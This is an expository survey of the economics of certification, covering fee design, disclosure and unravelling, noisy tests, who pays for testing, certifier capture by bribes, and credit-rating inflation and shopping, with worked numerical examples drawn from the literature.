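The menu works only if buyers see what each seller paid and sellers choose the right fee, even though all fees leave them equally well off. The certifier can give sellers a reason to choose the right fee by testing each one exactly with a small probability that rises with the fee. This leaves good sellers with a small profit and costs the certifier almost nothing.

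It does not rule out every bad equilibrium. All sellers might still choose the same fee if buyers assumed that anyone who chose a different one had θ = 0. Celik and Strausz set this outcome aside because another equilibrium is at least as good for everyone and better for some. That is a reason to hope the market avoids the bad outcome, but it does not guarantee that it will.

The certifier's reluctance to test depends on the assumption that its fee cannot vary with the result. If the fee could vary, the certifier could test everyone, charge 1 for a finding of high quality and nothing otherwise, and earn the full 1/2. Celik and Strausz exclude such fees, noting that regulators often prohibit them for fear of manipulation. They also assume only two levels of quality, because with more levels the seller's private information would no longer reduce to a single number.

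### A mediator that cannot test anything

Corrao studies an intermediary that has only soft information. It asks the sender to report its quality, having committed in advance to a payment for each possible report and to the message it will send the receiver. Rating agencies partly fit this model. Moody's, for example, warns that it is not an auditor and cannot always verify the information it receives.

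Every sender wants to look good, but better senders value a good impression more. Corrao compares the contract that earns a monopolist mediator the most with the contract that senders prefer, and finds that the monopolist's contract often reveals more.

To see why, suppose a sender's quality θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and a receiver's estimate m of that quality is worth θ × m to the sender. If the mediator reveals nothing and charges nothing, every estimate is 1/2 and senders get 1/4 on average. To reveal everything, the mediator has to stop bad senders from claiming to be good, which it can do by charging r²/2 for a report of r. Each sender then does best by reporting honestly, because a sender of quality θ who reports r gains θr − r²/2, which is highest at r = θ.

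Full revelation raises the average value of the estimates from 1/4 to 1/3, because it gives the highest estimates to the senders who value them most. But fees average 1/6, which leaves senders an average of 1/6, so as a group they would rather reveal nothing. The monopolist prefers full revelation, which earns it 1/6, because a sender of quality zero would pay nothing for an uninformative message. As with education in Spence's market, separating good senders from bad ones can cost senders more than they gain.

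In Lizzeri's market, by contrast, all sellers value a higher price equally. A monopolist cannot raise the sellers' total gain by giving the highest estimates to the best sellers, so it lacks that reason to reveal quality. Corrao's monopolist also leaves good senders some of the gains, while Lizzeri's takes everything above what the worst seller could get.

Boleslavsky and Kolb (2024) find a related effect when the monopolist does have tests to sell. The sender has private preferences and wants to influence the receiver's action. The monopolist distorts its menu of tests so that it can charge different senders different prices, which can make the tests more informative for the receiver.

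Corrao uses the contract that senders prefer to represent competition among rating agencies, which suggests that competition could reduce information. Lizzeri's model suggests the opposite, partly because the agencies compete for something different. If all senders bargain together, they may agree to an uninformative contract, but a rival agency can approach the best senders separately.

In the example, a rival could sell a favourable message at a price of 0.2. If senders above 0.4 buy it, the receiver estimates them at 0.7 and everyone else at 0.2. The message is worth θ/2 to a sender of type θ, so those above 0.4 want to buy it, and the rival earns an average of 0.12 per sender. A free contract that reveals nothing may therefore not survive once mediators can compete for individual customers.

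## Tests sold to buyers, or to sellers who do not know their own quality

Sellers know their quality in Lizzeri's model and know something about it in Celik and Strausz's, so buyers can learn from the certificates sellers choose. Other sellers know no more than buyers do. A town that issues a bond, for instance, has no particular expertise in judging the bond's risk. In some markets, the buyer rather than the seller pays for the test. Both differences affect what buyers can infer from a missing certificate, and therefore what a certifier can charge.

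### Sellers who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. In Dye's model, some managers have no information and cannot prove it.

Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and a quarter of sellers do not know theirs. In equilibrium, informed sellers below 1/3 stay silent. They make up another quarter of the market and average 1/6, while the uninformed average 1/2. The two silent groups together therefore average 1/3, which is what a seller at the cutoff would get by disclosing.

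If a share p of sellers is uninformed, the threshold equation in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a cutoff of √p/(1 + √p), below which informed sellers hide their results. When only 1 per cent of sellers are uninformed, the cutoff is 0.09, so nine sellers hide a bad result for every one who has no result to show.

Dye takes the share of uninformed sellers as given. If sellers buy their evidence from a certifier, that share depends on the certifier's test and fees.

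### A test the seller would rather avoid

*How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2022) models a seller and buyers who start out equally ignorant of the seller's quality. The certifier can charge one fee for running a test and another for disclosing the score. The seller sees the score before deciding whether to disclose it. Buyers cannot tell a seller who never took the test from one who is hiding a bad score.

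Credit ratings often work similarly. An agency gives the issuer a preliminary rating, and the issuer typically pays the full fee only if it completes the process.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Buyers bid against each other, so without a certifier the asset sells for 1/2. Tests do not change the average price, so the seller loses, on average, whatever the certifier earns.

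Suppose the certifier charges 1/2 for a test that reveals the asset's value exactly, and nothing to disclose the result. If buyers expect every seller to take the test, they assume that a silent seller's asset is worth 0. A seller who takes the test gets 1/2 for the asset on average and pays 1/2 for the test, which leaves zero on average, the same as skipping it. It is therefore an equilibrium for every seller to take the test, and the certifier collects the full 1/2.

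In a second equilibrium, nobody takes the test. Buyers then learn nothing from silence and pay 1/2 for an untested asset. A seller who took the test anyway could sell for 1 after a good result and stay silent and sell for 1/2 after a bad one, for an average of 3/4. That is only 1/4 more than the seller gets without the test, so no seller pays 1/2 for it and the certifier earns nothing.

Ali and colleagues prove that any combination of test and fees that could earn the certifier nearly all the surplus also has an equilibrium in which the certifier earns almost nothing.

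The certifier can rule out the second equilibrium by charging slightly less than 1/4. Sellers would then take the test even if buyers expected them not to, because the option to reveal a good score and hide a bad one is worth 1/4. Buyers know this, so they treat silence as a sign of a bad score and pay nothing for an asset without a disclosed score. The seller therefore needs the test to get any money. After the fee, the seller keeps slightly more than 1/4, although it could have had 1/2 by proving that it never took the test.

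In general, if μ is the asset's average value, s its score and d the disclosure fee, sellers take the test in every equilibrium when the testing fee is below

E[max(s − μ − d, 0)].

This is the value of the option to disclose when buyers expect no testing.

The seller takes the test only because buyers cannot see whether it did. If they could, it would decline the test and sell for 1/2. Forcing sellers to publish every result would have the same effect, since buyers would then know that a seller with no published result had not taken the test. Ali and colleagues cite Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), who found that sellers take a test when disclosure is voluntary but not when it is mandatory. Mandatory disclosure could therefore leave buyers knowing less.

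### Why the certifier makes its test noisy

The certifier can also earn about 1/4 by running the exact test for free and charging slightly less than 1/2 for disclosure. Only sellers with good assets, who are half of all sellers, pay the fee. To earn more at the same fee, the certifier has to give some worthless assets a score that their sellers would pay to disclose.

Ali and colleagues add a score of 3/4, which goes to a third of good assets and a ninth of worthless ones. The other good assets score 1 and the other worthless ones score 0. Sellers who score 3/4 or 1 disclose their scores. They make up 5/9 of all sellers, and revenue rises to about 0.278.

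If the certifier gave the middle score, 3/4, to more assets, some sellers might stop disclosing it. Suppose three-fifths of good assets and a fifth of worthless ones got that score, and buyers expected sellers to disclose only a score of 1. A silent seller would get 0.375, while a seller who disclosed a score of 3/4 would keep only about 0.25 after the disclosure fee. Sellers with that score would therefore stay silent, as buyers expected, and the certifier would earn just 0.1. With the original proportions and the same buyer expectations, a silent seller would get 0.25, slightly less than a seller with a score of 3/4 would keep by disclosing it, so this low-revenue equilibrium could not occur.

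With more possible scores, the certifier can mix more worthless assets in with good ones, but it has to rule out a bad equilibrium at each score. Suppose buyers expect silence from every seller with a score of s or less. A seller with a score of exactly s will disclose if s − d is more than the average of the scores at or below s. The certifier mixes in as many worthless assets as it can by making the two equal throughout the range of passing scores:

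s − d = E[s′ | s′ ≤ s].

Let G(s) be the share of scores at or below s, and H(s) the area under G up to s. Integration by parts shows that the right-hand side equals s − H(s)/G(s), so H(s) = d × G(s). Since G is the slope of H, H grows at a rate proportional to its own size. Both functions are therefore exponential, with G(s) proportional to e^(s/d).

With a disclosure fee of 1/2, this gives G(s) = e^(2s−2) for scores from 1/2 to 1. About 37 per cent of assets score 0, and the rest score between 1/2 and 1, with higher scores more common. If the certifier lowers the fee slightly, then in the only equilibrium every seller with a score above 0 discloses it. The certifier earns ½(1 − 1/e), or about 0.316, and no other combination of test and fees guarantees the certifier more.

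| Test | Fee | Lowest revenue in any equilibrium | Buyers' mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1/2 for testing | 0 | 0 or 0.25, depending on the equilibrium |
| Exact | Just under 1/2 for disclosure | 0.250 | 0 |
| Scores of 0, 3/4 and 1 | Just under 1/2 for disclosure | 0.278 | 0.042 |
| Exponential scores | Just under 1/2 for disclosure | 0.316 | 0.092 |

The exponential test guarantees the certifier about a quarter more revenue than the exact test in the second row, but it leaves buyers with 37 per cent of the uncertainty they would face with no test. If the certifier could charge only for testing, an exact test would be one of its best choices in this example. A ban on disclosure fees would then leave buyers fully informed and sellers better off.

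The certifier's share depends on how common good assets are. If one asset in ten is good, the certifier can guarantee itself about 95 per cent of what the seller would have received without it. If nine in ten are good, it can guarantee itself only 11 per cent. A good score raises the price far more when buyers expected a bad asset, so the option to disclose a good score is worth more.

Nobody in the model trades or invests differently because of the test, yet the certifier makes a profit. Ali and colleagues conclude that a certifier's profit is not in itself evidence that its information benefits anybody else, so a rating agency cannot prove its value to the market just by pointing out that issuers pay for its ratings. The model does not imply that real ratings are useless, because it deliberately leaves out possible benefits, such as matching safer assets with more cautious investors.

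### A certifier that leaves some sellers untested

Asseyer and Weksler also study sellers who do not initially know their own quality. In their model, each test costs the certifier c, and a seller can keep the good instead of selling it. A single fee covers both testing and disclosure.

Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and a good is worth half as much to its seller as to buyers. An untested good is then worth 1/4 on average to a seller who keeps it. If the certifier charges 1/4 for an exact test, there is an equilibrium in which every seller takes it. Unravelling pushes the price of an undisclosed good to zero. Sellers who take the test receive an average price of 1/2, which is 1/4 more than keeping the good is worth, so they are just willing to pay the fee. The certifier's profit is 1/4 − c per seller.

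The certifier can earn the same revenue with fewer tests. Suppose it raises the fee to 9/32, and eight-ninths of sellers take the test. The other ninth sell untested goods alongside tested sellers who are hiding results below 1/4. Goods without a disclosed result then have an average quality of 1/4, so they sell for 1/4. An untested seller gets 1/4 whether it sells the good or keeps it.

Tested sellers can now get 1/4 for a good that tests below 1/4. This happens a quarter of the time and gains them 1/8 on average when it does, so the test is worth 1/32 more than before. The certifier raises its fee by that amount, to 9/32. Its revenue is still 1/4 (8/9 × 9/32), but it saves a ninth of its testing costs.

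The certifier has created Dye's market, where silence is ambiguous, by leaving a ninth of sellers uninformed.

Suppose a regulator designs the test to inform buyers as well as possible but lets the certifier set the fee. The regulator's best test gives every good below 1/2 the same grade and reports exact quality above that. Goods with the lowest grade are worth 1/4 on average. If undisclosed goods also sell for 1/4, a tested seller gains nothing by hiding its result, so the certifier cannot charge extra for the option to hide it. The certifier does best by charging 1/4 and testing everyone.

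| Test | Fee | Sellers tested | Certifier's profit per seller | Buyers' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, as the certifier prefers | 9/32 | 8/9 | 1/4 − 8c/9 | 0.021 |
| One grade below 1/2 and exact above, as the regulator prefers | 1/4 | All | 1/4 − c | 0.010 |
| Exact, with the fee capped at 1/4 | 1/4 | All | 1/4 − c | 0 |

The regulator's test halves the error because it pools only goods below 1/2. Under the certifier's design, an untested good that buyers value at 1/4 may be worth anything up to 1. The regulator's test works by changing which fee is most profitable for the certifier, whereas Harbaugh and Rasmusen's coarse grades work by making a pass worth the burden of applying.

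Asseyer and Weksler prove that a regulator can always replace a profitable test that leaves some sellers out with a coarser one that gives buyers at least as much information. In this example, the regulator wouldn't need the coarser test if it could also cap the fee, because a cap of 1/4 would allow every seller to take the exact test (last row). The cap would reduce the certifier's profit by only c/9 per seller, so the certifier has little reason to leave sellers out if tests are cheap.

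Informing buyers does not make this market more efficient, because every good is sold anyway. The tests still cost money, so the regulator's design wastes more resources than the certifier's. Asseyer and Weksler acknowledge this and note that information would have social value if sellers could invest in quality or buyers could put better goods to better use.

The evidence for their account is limited. Asseyer and Weksler point out that the coarse Energy Star label covers 96 per cent of the US dishwasher market, compared with about half for the much finer ratings of municipal bonds. But their source for the bond figure, Ali and colleagues, makes the narrower claim that unrated bonds were more than half of an index of high-yield municipal bonds in 2019. About 30 per cent of all municipal bonds issued between March 1977 and December 1980 had no rating from Moody's or Standard and Poor's.

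### Which equilibrium to expect

Asseyer and Weksler assume that buyers and sellers settle on the equilibrium the certifier likes best. But in the example, buyers might expect nobody to take the test, and so pay 1/2 for an untested good. The test would then be worth only 1/8 to a seller, which is less than the fee under either design, so nobody would take it. The buyers' error would be 0.083.

A certifier worried about this could charge slightly less than 1/8. Sellers would then take an exact test whatever buyers expected, and buyers would learn everything. The coarser test therefore makes sense only if the certifier is confident enough to charge more.

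Ali and colleagues instead judge each scheme by its worst equilibrium for the certifier, and they give two reasons. First, the certifier may be unable to steer buyers and sellers towards the outcome it wants. Second, all of the certifier's revenue in their model comes from sellers, so its worst equilibrium is the best one for sellers, who may manage to coordinate on it with buyers.

Neither assumption suits every certifier. Buyers may already treat a missing rating from an established agency as bad news. A new certifier has more reason to plan for the worst case, because buyers are used to seeing goods without its certificate.

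### When the buyer pays

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) models a market in which sellers know their quality and either the buyer or the seller may pay for an exact test. Suppose a quarter of sellers have high-quality goods, which are worth 5 to the buyer and cost 2.5 to produce. The rest have low-quality goods, which are worth 1 and cost nothing to produce. The average good is worth only 2, so without a certifier high-quality sellers could not cover their costs. Assume for now that testing costs the certifier nothing.

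If sellers pay, the certifier charges 2.5, the whole profit margin on a high-quality good. High-quality sellers pay the fee and sell for 5, and low-quality sellers sell uncertified goods for 1. The certifier tests only a quarter of the goods, but the buyer knows the quality of all of them, because any seller with a high-quality good would have bought a certificate.

If the buyer pays for the test, a missing certificate reveals nothing about quality. The seller's asking price gives some indication, but low-quality sellers can ask the same high price as high-quality sellers. If the buyer tested every expensive good, no low-quality seller would do this and the tests would be pointless, but if the buyer never tested, they all would. In equilibrium, therefore, some low-quality sellers ask the high price and the buyer tests some of the time.

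Suppose a test costs the buyer 1. High-quality sellers ask for 3, and so do a third of low-quality sellers. Half of the goods offered at 3 are then low-quality, so a buyer who buys one untested gains nothing on average. Testing first and buying only if quality is high also gives an average gain of ½ × (5 − 3) − 1 = 0. The buyer tests two-thirds of these goods and buys the rest untested. A low-quality seller who asks for 3 therefore makes a sale a third of the time and earns 1 on average, the same as by asking for 1.

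| Who pays | Fee | Goods tested | Certifier's revenue per good | Buyer's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 2.5 | 25% | 0.625 | 0 |
| Buyer | 0.75 | 25% | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Buyer | 1 | 33% | 0.333 | 0.67 |

When the fee rises from 0.75 to 1, the buyer orders more tests. At a fee of 0.75, high-quality sellers ask a price of 4 and a ninth of low-quality sellers copy them, so a good priced at 4 has a 75 per cent chance of being high-quality. At a fee of 1, more low-quality sellers copy them, and the chance falls to 50 per cent.

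A test is most useful to a buyer when high and low quality are equally likely, so a certifier that charges buyers gains from keeping them as uncertain as possible. Stahl and Strausz show that it does this by raising its fee until the chance of high quality falls to one half, unless high-quality sellers would leave the market first. In the example, no buyer would pay more than 1 for a test.

Buyer-paid testing also prevents some worthwhile trades. At a fee of 1, a sixth of goods go unsold because the buyer's test exposes a low-quality seller who asked too much. These goods would sell if the two could renegotiate after the test, but low-quality sellers would then have less to lose by asking too much, and the buyer would have to test more often.

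These predictions depend on excluding many other equilibrium prices, which are possible if buyers distrust every price they do not expect. Stahl and Strausz exclude them by extending a standard refinement for signalling games.

Stahl and Strausz prove that the certifier earns more when sellers pay for the test than when buyers do, even if testing is costly. Total welfare is also higher when sellers pay, as long as the fee covers the cost of the test. In the German car industry, suppliers rather than carmakers request about 80 per cent of tests on car modules. That fits the theory, though it could also be because suppliers can arrange testing more cheaply.

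Subsidising the test can reverse the welfare result and make buyer-paid testing better than seller-paid testing. If the buyer pays almost nothing for a test, almost no low-quality seller asks a high price. The buyer then needs to test only about 80 per cent of expensive goods, or 20 per cent of all goods, compared with 25 per cent when sellers pay. The subsidy required depends on the cost of the test. If a test costs 0.5 in the example, the buyer must be charged less than about 0.31, but if it costs 0.05, a discount of 6 per cent is enough.

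Stahl and Strausz suggest that this may justify consumer organisations that sell test results to the public. One of these, Germany's Stiftung Warentest, had sales of 39.5 million euros in 2012 and received a subsidy of 3.5 million. If it broke even on that income, its prices were about 8 per cent below cost. That discount would be enough for the cheaper test in the example but not for the more expensive one.

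After the 2008 financial crisis, critics of credit rating agencies called for investors, rather than issuers, to pay for ratings. Stahl and Strausz argue that this would make the market less transparent if agencies were honest. They would support the change only if it made agencies much less likely to distort their ratings to please whoever pays.

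## What makes a certifier's promise credible

The certifiers and scorers discussed so far all keep to their announced rules. Recent theory still relies on this. In Celik and Strausz's 2026 model, for instance, contracts bind the certifier to the tests it sells. Without such a contract, a certifier must give every sender the report its rule prescribes, even if a sender offers money for a better one, and it must not release data that the rule withholds. A scorer like Ball's must also keep its weights after borrowers have responded to them, even though other weights would then predict better.

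### What an outsider could notice

Buyers can catch a certifier selling grades if they learn a product's exact quality after buying it. Catching one is harder when a grade gives only a probability. If one top-rated bond in a hundred should default, three or more in a hundred would default by chance about 8 per cent of the time, even if the grade was honest. A larger sample helps only so much, because a recession can make many sound bonds default together. *Believe Only What You See*, a paper on rating agencies, argues that investors can verify ratings of ordinary bonds but effectively not those of structured products, which pool many loans.

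If a certifier publishes data it promised to withhold, anyone can see that it broke its promise. Selling the data privately to one lender is much harder to detect, because other lenders would notice only that a competitor was choosing its borrowers unusually well.

If the formula is public, a borrower can easily detect a change of weights by recomputing the score from their own file. Even a secret linear formula is hard to hide for long. With k features it has k + 1 unknown numbers, so anyone with k + 1 sufficiently different files and their scores can solve for it. Borrowers will find it harder to tell why the weights changed. A scorer may have good reason to update them after a change in the economy, and could use that as an excuse when it is actually exploiting how borrowers responded to the old weights.

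### A bribe today against fees tomorrow

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) examines when a certifier's reputation is worth more to it than a bribe. Economists call a certifier *captured* if it secretly takes money for a false report.

In each period, a new seller arrives with a good whose quality is uniform between 0 and 1. The certifier charges a fee p for an exact report, and each test costs it c. As in earlier examples, sellers with quality above 2p apply, so the certifier's average profit per period is (1 − 2p)(p − c). Buyers discover the true quality when they use the good. If the certificate was false, they never trust the certifier again.

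Before testing, the certifier can offer to certify the good as a 1 for a bribe. Uncertified goods sell for p, their average quality, so a seller who would not otherwise apply will pay up to 1 − p for the false certificate. A bribe of b is worth only λb to the certifier, because secret payments are often indirect. Arthur Andersen, for example, allegedly gave Enron favourable audits in exchange for other lucrative work.

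Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of money next period. All future profits are then worth δ/(1 − δ) times the average profit per period. The certifier stays honest if the largest bribe is worth no more than the profits it would lose:

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c).

Solving for the discount factor gives

δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)].

Suppose tests cost nothing and the certifier gets the full value of a bribe. The most profitable fee is 1/4, which earns 1/8 per period. A bribe can be as high as 3/4, or six periods' profit, so the certifier will refuse it only if its discount factor is at least 6/7, about 0.857.

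Raising the fee to 0.293 lowers this threshold for the discount factor to 0.854. With a higher fee, better goods go uncertified, so uncertified goods sell for more and a false certificate adds less to the price. The maximum bribe therefore falls to 0.707, while profit per period falls only slightly, to 0.121. A certifier whose discount factor lies between the two thresholds must charge more than the usual monopoly fee to be credible. That range is very narrow in this example, but at any discount factor, the certifier's promise isn't credible if the fee is too low.

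| Discount factor | Lowest honest fee, one certifier | Sellers certified | Lowest honest fee, two certifiers with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.235 | 53% | None |
| 0.90 | 0.131 | 74% | None |
| 0.95 | 0.056 | 89% | 0.122 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 98% | 0.021 |

When two certifiers share the market, each expects half the future business but could take as large a bribe today as a sole certifier could. They therefore need higher fees to stay honest, and at a discount factor of 0.9 no fee is high enough. Strausz shows that price competition pushes the fee down to the lowest level at which a certifier would stay honest, and only one certifier can survive at that fee. A rival can't undercut that certifier, because buyers know that a cheaper one would take bribes.

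This limits how much competition can help buyers. In Lizzeri's market, rivals cut their fees towards zero until almost every seller bought an exact report, but here buyers would not believe reports sold at such low fees. At a discount factor of 0.95, the buyers' mean squared error is about 0.0001 with one certifier charging the lowest fee that keeps it honest, and 0.0012 with two.

The same reasoning explains why sellers might hire a certifier instead of vouching for their own goods. Suppose m sellers take turns selling, and each could gain 1 by passing off a worthless good as perfect. They can build their own reputations only if δᵐ is at least 2/3, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, three sellers could do this, but four could not, because each would wait too long between sales. A certifier that works for all of them has more future business to lose.

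The discount factor in these calculations applies from one job to the next, so it should be close to 1 for a busy certifier. Reputation then looks like a strong safeguard if buyers detect every false certificate at once, as Strausz assumes. But if detection takes years, the certifier can sell many false certificates before it loses any business. Stolper models a certifier that sells inflated certificates in equilibrium.

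After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required American firms to separate auditing from consulting. The separation makes bribes harder to disguise as consulting work. But Strausz warns that it also reduces the future income an auditor would lose by cheating, which could make capture more likely.

### Why a vaguer certificate can be easier to trust

A certifier can also resist bribes by making its best certificate harder to profit from. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) studies sellers who must invest to produce good quality.

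Suppose a good is worth either 1 or nothing, and a seller who spends e²/2 produces a valuable one with probability e. If the certifier reports quality exactly and charges 1/2, only sellers with valuable goods apply. They keep 1/2, so sellers choose e = 1/2. The certifier then earns 1/4 per seller, the most it can. A seller with a worthless good would pay almost 1 for a false certificate. So the certifier is honest only if its discount factor is at least 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8.

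The certifier could instead issue gold and silver certificates. Two-thirds of valuable goods, chosen at random, get gold, and the other third and all worthless goods get silver. A quarter of silver goods are valuable, so a silver good sells for 1/4. A valuable good sells for 1/2 more on average than a worthless one, so sellers invest as much as before. The certifier charges every seller 1/4, which is what it earned per seller before.

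A seller with a worthless good would again pay up to 1 for gold. But this seller would otherwise have paid the fee of 1/4, so the certifier gains only 3/4 by taking the bribe. A discount factor of 0.75 is now enough to keep the certifier honest. Sellers with valuable goods might also pay to avoid the risk of getting silver, and buyers could not detect those bribes. In this example, though, any bribe those sellers would be willing to pay is less tempting to the certifier.

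The buyers' error rises from zero to 0.125, half of what it would be if they knew only that sellers had chosen e = 1/2. But if the discount factor is between 0.75 and 0.8, exact reports are not credible. Without a credible certificate, nobody invests, and the buyers' error is zero only because they correctly conclude that every good is worthless.

A plain pass mark can work in a similar way. If goods are worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and only the top two kinds pass, in equal numbers, a certified good sells for 0.75. Nobody will pay 1 for a false certificate, because no certified good sells for that much. Pollrich and Wagner note that, at the extreme, nobody has reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing, such as Lizzeri's. But such a certificate would also give sellers no reason to invest.

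Only some kinds of vagueness make a certifier's promise more credible. If worthless goods sometimes received gold by chance, buyers could not tell chance from bribery. They would have to punish the certifier for some honest results, and Pollrich and Wagner prove that such a rule is no easier to sustain than exact reporting. Several of the noisy tests in earlier sections have this problem. For example, buyers would find it hard to police the platform whose reports are wrong one time in five, because errors are part of its rule.

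Pollrich and Wagner observe that certifiers in small markets such as wine often use only a few grades, while bond raters use many. That fits their theory, since a certifier with little future business has less reputation to lose. But the application costs in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model could also explain this pattern.

### Credit ratings: inflation and shopping

Rating agencies began charging issuers instead of investors partly because of the Penn Central default. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, attribute the switch partly to fast photocopiers, which let investors copy rating books without paying. An issuer that disliked its preliminary rating could then decline to have it published.

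Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an agency that earns its fee only if the issuer publishes the rating. Issuers will not pay to publish bad ratings, so the agency may be tempted to call a bad investment good. Investors find out only if the investment defaults, and then ignore the agency in future. Let e be the accuracy of the agency's analysis, p the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ the value of the agency's future profits. The agency inflates its rating if

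fee > e × p × ρ.

For example, suppose the agency's analysis is 90 per cent accurate and its future profits are worth 40. If 20 per cent of bad investments default, inflating a rating has an expected cost of 7.2 (0.9 × 0.2 × 40), so the agency will do it for a fee of 10. If 40 per cent default, the expected cost rises to 14.4 and the same fee is too small. Rating inflation is therefore more likely in a boom, when fewer investments fail. A boom may also bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, which raises the fee an issuer will pay.

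Issuers can mislead these trusting investors even when every agency is honest, by approaching several agencies and showing only the good ratings. This is called *rating shopping*. Suppose each agency wrongly gives a bad investment a good rating one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent. The issuer of a bad investment then has a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one good rating from one agency, 19 per cent from two and 27 per cent from three. Investors who understood this would treat a missing rating as bad news, as in the unravelling argument, but trusting investors do not. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies produce less total surplus than one, under assumptions that include a minimum share of trusting investors. Two honest agencies are still better than a monopolist that inflates its ratings.

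The evidence on competition is mixed. Becker and Milbourn, whose work Jeon and Lovo summarise, found that as Fitch's share of the corporate bond market grew, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher and less informative ratings. This is what we would expect if agencies competed to please issuers, although Fitch's growth was not randomly assigned. In insurance, by contrast, Standard & Poor's entered a market that A. M. Best had held alone and applied stricter standards than A. M. Best did.

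A survey by the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, provides more direct evidence that clients influence ratings. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) report in an earlier draft that 11 per cent of the survey's 1,940 respondents said they had seen an agency change a rating under outside pressure. The survey does not show what share of ratings such pressure affected. Agencies had reason to fear losing large clients. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the business.

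### When reputation fails

Agencies answered such criticism by saying they had too much reputation to lose. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, show that this argument holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from sources other than rating complex products.

Suppose an agency examines 100 complex deals a year, of which 50 deserve a good rating, and earns 1 for each good rating it publishes. Approving all of them would earn it an extra 50, but with a 10 per cent chance of being caught and losing future income worth four years' earnings. If the agency earns Y a year from other work, its expected loss from cheating is 0.1 × 4 × (50 + Y). This exceeds 50 only if Y is above 75, so cheating is unprofitable only if other work brings in more than 60 per cent of an honest agency's income.

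In Mathis and colleagues' model, an agency that depends on rating complex products inflates its ratings at least some of the time, and always does so once its reputation is good enough. It can build trust with accurate ratings and then profit from that trust. They tested this on subprime mortgage securities and found that, other things equal, the share that the three main agencies rated AAA rose over eight years.

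That trend is consistent with ratings inflation, but mistakes could also have caused it. About 60 per cent of structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, according to Jeon and Lovo, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate issues. Moody's later downgraded 36,346 tranches, the slices into which issuers divide these products. But Fitch's model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and a fall of 2 per cent was enough to make it fail. Investors could not easily tell from the losses whether a rating had been corrupt or based on a bad forecast.

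Investors may also be unable to punish an agency they no longer trust. US regulators long used ratings to decide which bonds banks and funds could hold, so issuers needed a rating whether or not it was informative. Jeon and Lovo, who call this the "regulatory license" view of ratings, note that the main agencies remained powerful after the financial crisis damaged their reputations. In Strausz's terms, a certifier would keep much of its future income even if captured, so it would have little reason to refuse a bribe.

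### What can stand in for reputation

Publishing the formula guards against unannounced changes to its weights. It also exposes bought grades, as long as the data behind them are true. But a lender needs a borrower's file to check the score, and the score is useful partly because it hides that file from the lender. Borrowers can check their own scores, but a borrower who bought a better score is unlikely to report it.

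An independent auditor can check scores in confidence and look for private sales of data. Audits can also catch a certifier that cheats without taking bribes. In 2002, the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory, apparently to save money, carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease). Retesting a random sample could have revealed the problem. But an auditor is itself a certifier and, as the Enron case shows, needs its own reason to be honest.

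Liability increases what a certifier loses if a court finds that it sold grades or leaked data. Rating agencies in the US long faced little risk of liability. Bolton and colleagues note that the agencies were immune from one important securities-law claim and won most other cases by arguing that ratings are free speech. Liability is also a poor way to enforce a promise about weights, because re-estimated weights give the lender a better prediction from the current data, so that lender has no loss to sue over.

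Non-profit ownership makes a certifier less interested in selling grades, but it may make it harder for the certifier to keep its promises to withhold data and leave its weights unchanged. A certifier that cares only about informing receivers is the most tempted to break those promises once senders have acted.

Regulators can change how certifiers earn their fees. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main rating agencies that they would charge issuers up front. In Bolton and colleagues' model, up-front fees remove the reason to inflate ratings but do not stop issuers from shopping for favorable ones. To stop that, agencies would also have to publish every rating an issuer pays for. An agency that has already been paid may do careless work, so Bolton and colleagues also recommend oversight of its methods. Flat fees can also make an honest monopolist disclose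 less, as in Pollrich and Strausz's model.

Other proposals aim to weaken the tie between agency and issuer. *Seller paid Ratings* (2022) suggests that agencies disclose their fees, as underwriters must disclose their commissions. This would help investors spot suspicious payments, but not favours in other forms. In Wang and Xu's (2015) model, agencies report truthfully if a third party pays them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study a system in which a board would choose the agency for each structured product while the issuer still paid. Jeon and Lovo expect such a system to reduce the conflict over initial ratings, but issuers could still shop for additional ones.

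The same act required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. If issuers no longer need a rating to satisfy regulators, a rating agency that loses investors' trust should also lose business, which would make reputation a stronger safeguard. The effect may be limited, because many private contracts and investment guidelines still require ratings.
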